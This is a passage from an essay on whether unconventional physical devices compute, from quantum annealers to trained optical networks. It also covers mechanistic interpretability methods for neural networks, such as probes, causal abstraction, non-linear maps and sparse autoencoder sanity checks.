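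They couldn't calculate correct answers for the largest problems, so they checked whether certain statistics changed with size and annealing time as the theory of phase transitions predicts. A table of earlier results couldn't have supported this check, because it gives no basis for predicting how a larger system should behave. But the check is less direct than a comparison with correct answers, since systems that differ in detail can follow the same scaling law. A machine might therefore follow the law and still get individual correlations wrong.

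King and colleagues also claimed that no known classical method could match the machine's accuracy in a reasonable time, but others soon challenged this. Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, used compressed descriptions of quantum states, adapted to each layout. Their results were more accurate than the machine's on two kinds of layout and about as accurate on a third. Mauron and Carleo (2025), in *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics*, used a different method and reported accuracy similar to the machine's. D-Wave researchers and co-workers replied in a comment on the tensor-network paper (2025) that such advances narrow the range of problems beyond the reach of classical methods but don't eliminate it.

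The most recent challenge is *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* by Wiersema (2026), one of King's co-authors. Wiersema's simulations approximately matched the machine's errors on all four layouts for problems with known correct answers, though the method had trouble with larger versions of one of them. A simulation of a harder biclique problem with 72 spins also agreed closely with the machine.

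These simulations are further evidence that D-Wave's machine computes, although they weaken the claim that it does something classical computers can't. *Quantum Annealing* (2026), a review, describes classical simulation as a controlled reference for checking such machines. Wiersema's 72-spin result is especially helpful because it concerns the layout on which the machine's error had risen with size. Two such different methods are unlikely to produce the same errors, so their agreement is evidence for both.

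D-Wave's machine is therefore no longer just a black box, at least for fast runs that simulate spin glasses. This doesn't show that it finds the best solution to a scheduling problem. A user can easily calculate the energy of the arrangement it returns and compare it with other solvers' results, but this doesn't prove that no better arrangement exists. *Neural and Tensor Networks in the Study of Quantum Annealing Processors* (2026), a thesis, recommends comparing the machines with strong classical methods on energy use and the variety of their solutions, as well as the best solution found.

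### Larger devices and longer chains

Testing alone can't justify trust in even a fairly small digital circuit. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years. But engineers can build the circuit from 32 copies of a one-bit adder, which has only eight possible inputs. They can test the one-bit adder on all eight, then use a theory of how the copies combine to justify trusting the whole circuit.

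Horsman and colleagues think phenomenological theories are inadequate here. A display or a slime mould scales up by becoming a bigger version of itself, and in 2014 they thought D-Wave's machines arguably did too. Results from small versions may suggest a trend, but projecting it to larger sizes is notoriously difficult.

Combining parts also demands more precision than using them separately. In *When does an unconventional substrate compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and Kendon warn that a theory good enough for its original purpose may be too imprecise for computing, because errors can grow from step to step. According to the 2018 chapter, for example, the design of Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century calculating machine, the Difference Engine, relied on a theory developed for clockwork, but small differences between the gears and the theory caused errors that spread through the machine. The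 engine at the Science Museum in London has more precise modern parts, which make these errors negligible.

These are strong reasons to want a theory of how parts combine, but such a theory needn't explain what happens inside each part. People who build circuit boards from bought chips usually work from data sheets, which list the permitted voltages, loads and temperatures. The owner of several XOR films could write similar sheets, add a switch to restore each output to 0 or 1 volt, and test whether films that meet the specifications work together. The result would be a phenomenological theory of composition. It would take a lot of work because each film would need its own sheet, whereas a chip maker can rely on thousands of chips being nearly alike.

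Making a single film larger is harder to justify in this way, because its parts have no boundaries where anything can be measured. Horsman and colleagues' objection seems right for a larger film.

Stepney and Kendon have since proposed a more permissive method with Kalita and other colleagues. To design a programming language for a new device, they first model its physics. Where textbook physics isn't enough, they allow a phenomenological model with machine-learned parameters, or a theoretical model corrected by experiments. Such a model could predict how the device responds to inputs that nobody has tried, but one would still have to test how far to trust its predictions.

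### Training a device without a model of it

People who train physical devices as neural networks have to decide how detailed a model of the device they need. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The usual training method, backpropagation, works backwards through the formula to find how a small change in each weight would affect the error. In a physical neural network, a device such as an optical system replaces part of the formula, and its settings serve as weights. Working backwards exactly through the device requires knowing its equations.

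One solution is to train a simulation of the device, often called a digital twin, and copy the settings to the real device. The results can be poor if the simulation is inaccurate. In *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022) propose a hybrid called physics-aware training, in which the real device produces the output and a digital model estimates how to change the settings.

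Suppose a device outputs 1.2 times its setting, but its model predicts an output equal to the setting, and the target output is 0.6. Training on the model alone gives a setting of 0.6, at which the real output is 0.72. In the hybrid method, the trainer measures the error of 0.12 and lowers the setting by, say, half of that, to 0.54, which brings the output to 0.648. The next step lowers the setting to 0.516 and the output to about 0.619, and further steps approach the target. The model's error of 20 per cent does little harm because the measurements correct for it. But if the model had the sign wrong, so that it predicted a lower output for a higher setting, each step would increase the error.

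*Model-free Optical Processors using In Situ Reinforcement Learning with Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that hybrid methods still need a close match between model and device, which gets harder to maintain as devices become more complex. The simplest method that needs no model is to change one setting at a time slightly and measure the effect. For a device with 1,000 settings, estimating a single step this way takes 1,000 extra measurements, and the paper identifies measurement as the main bottleneck of model-free training on hardware.

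Other researchers have looked for shortcuts:

- Nakajima, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Physical deep learning with biologically inspired training method*, use random projections of the error in place of the device's true responses to changes in its settings.
- Guo, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning*, train each layer separately by running the network forwards, but demonstrate this for optics only in simulation.
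- *Training deep physical neural networks with local physical information bottleneck* (2026) reports local training on electronic chips and optical hardware without an auxiliary digital model, and says that the method can adapt to severe hardware faults.

It isn't clear whether training with or without a digital model takes fewer resources overall. *Model-free front-to-end training of a large high performance laser neural network* (2025) notes that a digital model takes a lot of resources to prepare, while model-free updates are less accurate, so training takes more steps. It calls for a detailed comparison.

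These methods show that people can find good settings for a device without a theory of it, as evolutionary searches had already shown. The methods don't show how the device will behave in untested cases. A digital model of the device isn't a physical theory of it, but if an engineer fits the model to measurements of the device, it is a phenomenological theory too and can predict behavior between the measured points.

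### A theory for whatever physics offers

Some researchers want a general theory of all such devices. Jaeger observes in *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"* (2020) that unconventional computing lacks formal foundations. Digital computing, by contrast, has several theories, including those of automata, programming languages, logic and computational complexity. Jaeger, Noheda and van der Wiel propose in *Toward a formal theory for computing machines* (2023) to build a theory for other devices, starting with what one can measure in a physical system.

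Such a theory of computing could give engineers a better vocabulary than Boolean logic for materials that respond gradually and retain traces of their past. It might also help them choose which measurements to make on a new film. But someone would still have to find out what a particular film does, just as engineers can't use the theory of Turing machines to predict whether a transistor will switch at 0.7 volts.

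### How close, and whose confidence

Even a good theory predicts a device's outputs only approximately. Fletcher objects that AR theory doesn't determine how to measure the difference between prediction and result, or how small it must be. AR theory also requires confidence but doesn't specify whose. If these questions are open, there may be no objective answer to whether a theory of the device is valid.

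His solution is to let the purposes and interests of the agent using the device settle the distance and the tolerance. The theory is then valid for computing a function f if, for every input c in the function's domain,

D(R(H(R̃(E(c))))) ≈ε f(c)

Here E turns the question into a description of the device, R̃ sets up the device to match that description, H is what the device does, R describes the result, and D turns this second description into the answer. The whole procedure must give the right answer to within ε.

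This makes ε depend on a person, but once that person states a tolerance, measurements can show whether the film fails to meet it.

The condition also leaves out the device's internal processes. It compares only the decoded answer with the correct answer, whereas Fletcher's basic definition of validity compared the device's final state with the state its theory predicted. The user still needs enough theory to set the inputs and read the output, but a film could meet the condition even if nobody could derive any of its output voltages.

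Fletcher answers the question about confidence by restricting users to agents, who can gain evidence about a theory. He also allows an agent to attempt a computation without being sure it will succeed. In his view, an unsuccessful attempt isn't a computation.

That last step seems too strict. Horsman and colleagues mention a fault in the floating-point unit of Intel's Pentium chip. If the chip got one division wrong, it would be more natural to say that it had made a mistake than that it hadn't been computing. A claim can allow for this by treating many answers as a single result and setting ε to the fraction that may be wrong, as with the flower sorter. The claim about the Pentium could then be true despite the fault.

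### What a laptop user needs to know

Most laptop users have no theory of their machine, but Fletcher counts its designers' knowledge as available to them. Even among the designers, probably nobody knows the whole theory in detail. The 2018 chapter lists parts of it ranging from transistors and processor architecture to programming languages and compilers, which are usually the work of different specialists. So if computing with a laptop requires a theory, it must be enough for a community to have that theory collectively.

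A laptop seems able to compute even if no one has a theory of its physics. Suppose every chip designer disappeared overnight, along with all the textbooks and records. A laptop that added correctly yesterday would still add correctly today, and it would be strange to say that it had stopped computing. Its owner would have years of experience as grounds for trusting it but, much like the owner of an evolved film, would have only a phenomenological theory and no one to ask about the physics.

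On mechanistic and causal accounts, the device wouldn't have stopped computing, because those accounts don't require anyone to know what a device computes. AR theory could agree, since the owner would still encode, decode and have well-founded confidence. The accounts differ only when that confidence is missing, as with an untested film that would classify every flower correctly. Horsman and colleagues would call using the film an experiment, though it could be computing the classification while its user is finding out whether it does.

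A physical theory therefore seems unnecessary for computing, and tests can replace it as grounds for trust when the new cases are similar enough to the tested ones. If the designers disappeared, their absence would matter more when the laptop broke, because an engineer can now use the theory to trace a wrong sum to a particular component and replace it. If a film starts giving wrong answers, its owner can only change the conditions, run the search again or make another film.

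## Applying the same tests to trained neural networks

Training a neural network adjusts its weights until the outputs are right, but nobody chooses the steps that produce them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find those steps. A researcher might claim, for example, that a language model first determines whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, then uses the result to choose between "is" and "are".

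To support a claim like this, the researcher needs a map from the network's activations, which are the numbers its neurons produce for a given input, to the variables of an algorithm. The map works like a film's decoding, except that it applies to intermediate states. People seldom argue about which function the whole network computes, because its designers settle how words go in and come out before training starts. The claim is therefore more like a film owner's claim that the film computes XOR by first computing OR and NAND. As with the film, if the researcher can choose any map, the algorithm may come from the map rather than the network.

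### Probes and their controls

An early method was to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the network's activations. The probe itself may learn that "walk" is usually a verb, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, so even 97 per cent accuracy at telling nouns from verbs would not show that the network computes parts of speech.

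Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks as a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, every distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. The network can't have learned these labels, so any success must come from the probe learning them itself. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a large probe gets 97 per cent on the real task and 92 on the control, while a simple one gets 96 and 71. The simple probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 25 points rather than 5, so it is much better evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones with similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging.

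Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probes need controls but criticised this one in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). The control task always gives "love" the same label, although in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best way to do the control task is therefore to memorise a list of words and their labels, which isn't much like the real task. Voita and Titov's alternative, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), measures roughly how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A complicated probe takes more bits to describe, which raises the total.

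Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents selectivity as a standard baseline. Researchers now also design controls to test for specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce a right answer when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they were detecting more than position.

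Even a selective probe shows only that the activations contain the information. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt three conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state must carry information about it, the system must use that information to do the task, and the state must be capable of being wrong. A probe tests the first condition. Testing the second requires changing the state and seeing what the network does.

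### Swapping part of one run into another

Causal abstraction is a test of whether a simple causal model describes a complicated system. Researchers intervene on both and compare the results. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has two inner variables. B₁ records whether the first pair matches, B₂ records whether the second does, and the answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

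A simplified version of their network takes four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. It has four inner neurons:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂), b = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

c = max(0, x₃ − x₄), d = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Its output is y = |(a + b) − (c + d)|, and an output of 0 means "yes". Both a and b are 0 when the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 when it doesn't. The proposed map therefore reads B₁ from a and b together, and B₂ from c and d.

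To test the map, one runs the network on a base input and a source input, then repeats the base run with a and b replaced by their values from the source run. The corresponding change in the algorithm is to replace B₁ with its value for the source input.

| Run | a | b | c | d | y | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No | No |
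| Source input 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No | No |
| Base, with a and b from the source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Base, with only a from the source | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No | Yes |

Neither input gives "yes" by itself. The algorithm predicts "yes" after the swap, because the source's first pair matches and so does the base's second pair, and the network also outputs "yes". The last row tests the claim that neuron a alone carries B₁. The algorithm still predicts "yes", but the network outputs "no", so the claim is false.

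Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The condition is close to the commuting square of AR theory, with activations along the bottom edge and the algorithm's variables along the top. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) draw such a square in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. The swaps make the test stricter because the two routes must also agree after researchers change an intermediate state.

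### Which translations to admit

Variables in trained networks usually share neurons. A network might store one variable in the sum of two activations and another in their difference. Suppose the activations are 3 and 1 in the base run, so their sum is 4 and their difference is 2. In the source run, the sum is 10. To replace only the first variable with its source value, one sets the activations to 6 and 4, which makes the sum 10 and leaves the difference at 2.

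Geiger and colleagues call such a change of variables a translation, and they require that the original activations can always be recovered from the new variables. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if, after some allowed translation, groups of the new variables correspond to the algorithm's variables and respond to interventions in the same way. Chalmers's rule about separate regions needed an allowance for virtual memory, and this account makes that allowance precise. In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues studied a network trained on hierarchical equality. They could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons, but they found a match after rotating the activations, which is a simple kind of linear translation.

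Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which translations one allows. Geiger and colleagues show the effect of a permissive choice, using a circuit with two inner parts. The first, D₁, records whether the first pair matches. The second, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part of the circuit records whether the second pair matches. But if the translation defines B₂ as "D₁ and D₂ are equal", the circuit implements the same two-step algorithm as before.

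The translation requires strange-looking interventions. To set B₁ to "match", one has to fix D₁ and rewire D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair. Many people would say this circuit doesn't use the two-step algorithm, and that the translation has added the missing step. Geiger and colleagues share this intuition but think it is about what makes a good explanation. They would still say the circuit implements the algorithm relative to that translation.

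### Non-linear maps and untrained networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the translation, causal abstraction becomes trivial. Under five assumptions, some map will match any network to any algorithm for the task:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
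3. In every layer, some set of activations produces each possible output.
4. The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, for the algorithm to fit.
5. The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the second assumption lets a map recover the whole input from the activations, and the third lets it set new activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. Decoding the prime-testing turnstile worked in much the same way. The theorem is stronger than Putnam's in one respect, because the match must also hold under interventions.

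A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds. The first assigned neurons directly to the algorithm's variables, the second was linear, and the third was a reversible neural network that could transform the activations non-linearly. They tested these maps on a three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality. For the algorithms that compute one or both of the pairwise comparisons, the linear map did much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. That would normally suggest that the comparisons are no longer stored there in a usable form. But the non-linear map did almost perfectly in every layer, so that conclusion depended on the choice of map.

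They then applied the non-linear maps to untrained networks, whose weights were still random. Interchange intervention accuracy exceeded 80 per cent.

The results for language models were more extreme. In the task, a sentence describes one person giving something to another, and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm's single inner variable records the order of the two names. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learn the task. A non-linear map reached 100 per cent accuracy on models of every size before any training. The largest model starts to get the task right at about training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training.

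These untrained models break the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem occurs in practice even where the theorem doesn't apply. The experiment also serves as a control, like removing the material from between the electrodes. If the algorithm can be mapped equally well onto an untrained network, mapping it onto a trained one is no evidence that training put it there.

The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. Sutter and colleagues admit that this makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but they can't give a formal reason to believe they are. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

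In a further test, the non-linear maps had low accuracy when none of the names in the test sentences had been used to train the maps. The earlier tests had also used new examples, but with familiar names. A map can evidently pass a test on new examples of the same kind and still depend on details unrelated to the algorithm.

### Replies, and a problem with linear maps

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. They say that every network that meets the assumptions does implement every suitable algorithm in the minimal sense, because the map would let someone control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that not every such claim is explanatory. An explanation should help predict what a system will do with untested inputs or after further training.

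Suppose a child can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. Failure would suggest that the algorithm we attributed to the child was too general. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle variations on a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

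Their claim that the maps in the theorem were strikingly hard to find in practice is true of only one of the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried. That algorithm copies the first input before doing anything else, and even the non-linear maps stayed at about 50 per cent on it. The difficulty of finding a map therefore offers little protection, and we have to rely mostly on the test on unfamiliar inputs.

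Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can mislead. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model to record whether a sentence's subject is male or female. Nothing in the model reads this neuron, so the model's behavior does not change. The model also has a direction in its activations that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can combine the two into one variable, and swapping that variable then makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb.

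Suppose, using invented numbers, that the idle neuron has the value −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". The verb direction has the value −1 for both, because both are singular, and the model writes "are" only if that value is above 0. The map's variable is a direction at 45 degrees to both. Replacing its value in a sentence about a man with its value from a sentence about a woman adds 3 to each of the other two values, so the verb direction goes from −1 to 2 and the model writes "are".

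An ordinary run would expose this case, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman". A spurious variable that agreed with the model's normal behaviour would be harder to notice. Sutter and colleagues used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to find such variables in real models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a high score under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description of a network.

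### How many explanations fit one small network

Restricting the map to simple readings of individual neurons still leaves a great many explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, meaning every part that connects the inputs to the output, and run each one with the rest removed.

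They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, so that every neuron's reading followed correctly from the readings of the neurons before it. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network that matched them under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

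When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits grew from 38 to 910,000. The median found by starting with algorithms grew from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one explanation when the search started with algorithms, and none did when it started with circuits. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

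These counts need some care because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms, but also if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If two neurons carry the same signal, a researcher could assign a variable to either, and the choice would reveal little about how the network computes XOR. It is more serious that two different algorithms both passed with perfect scores, because a researcher then can't use the test to determine which steps the network takes.

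Later papers have built this lack of uniqueness into their definitions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) assumes that several maps may link the same network and the same algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions need not show where in the network each variable is.

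Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same network depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that allows this. That seems right, but it is less useful to someone who wants to repair a fault, because two explanations that agree on every tested input may point to different neurons. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve this, since simplicity did not single out one explanation in the experiments. Méloux and colleagues also ask why one extra neuron should count against an entirely different account.

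They concede that language models are very different from these tiny networks, but they also found the problem in a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Readable features in random networks

Researchers who don't have an algorithm in mind often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. One feature might respond to legal terms and another to DNA sequences. To judge the result, researchers commonly have a language model write a short description of each feature, then test whether the description helps the model pick out the words that activate the feature.

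Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on untrained networks. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and compared each trained model with the same model before training, and with two versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. One version kept the learned vectors that stand for words, and the other randomised them too. As a further control, they gave the trained model new random numbers in place of a word each time it appeared.

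In the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained one. Only the control with inconsistent words scored close to chance. In the smaller models, the random versions scored lower, so the scores did sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones.

The descriptions of the random networks' features could still have been correct. A random network still turns the same word into the same pattern, and a feature that responds only to that word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also checked how many different words activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract, but in random models they didn't. This measure can therefore show a difference that the usual score misses. Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders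 find nothing real in trained networks, and they mention a study of chess-playing models in which the method found much more structure in trained models than in random ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder and left the network as it was. In one version, for example, they fixed at random the direction in the activations that each feature stands for. On real language models, the partly random autoencoders scored almost the same as fully trained ones:

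| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Some of these baselines are less random than they sound. One lets each direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. Each direction can therefore turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves some room for learning.

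Their other experiment avoids this difficulty because they made the activations from 3,200 features they had defined, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. In the more realistic version of this data, some features were used much more often than others. On that version, three of the four kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mostly those used most often. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well from features other than the ones that produced them.

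### What full access changes

An important difference between networks and films is that anyone who has a network's file knows its weights and arithmetic completely. They can calculate every activation for any input, copy the network exactly, and change any number in it without disturbing the rest. Geiger and colleagues compare this to being able to record and alter a brain's activity at will.

Researchers can swap part of one run of a neural network into another. Doing this with a film would require setting its inside to a state it had with a different input, and nobody knows how to do that. Even measuring a device can disturb it, as happened with Thompson's circuit. A copy of a network's weights also behaves like the original, whereas a second film may need its own search. Heap and colleagues could make a random network for comparison by changing numbers in a file, but a comparable control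 for a film requires making and testing another piece of material.

The claims also differ in what they are about. Geiger and colleagues treat implementation as a relation between two mathematical models, so any claim about a physical object has to begin with a suitable model of that object. A network is already such a model, and chip engineers have made sure that the hardware follows it, but no such model is available for a film.

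A network lacks a higher-level description. Its weights determine the answer to every prompt, but researchers generally find those answers by running the network, one prompt at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word prompts. To say something about all prompts of a certain kind, such as that the model will always make the verb agree with the subject, a researcher needs a shorter account of what the weights do, and giving that account involves choosing a map.

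Even a complete physical theory of the film would therefore not settle whether it computes OR and NAND on the way to XOR. With accurate equations for every nanotube, the film's owner could simulate the film and swap parts of its runs at will. But the answer would still depend on which maps the owner allowed, and several incompatible accounts might fit equally well.
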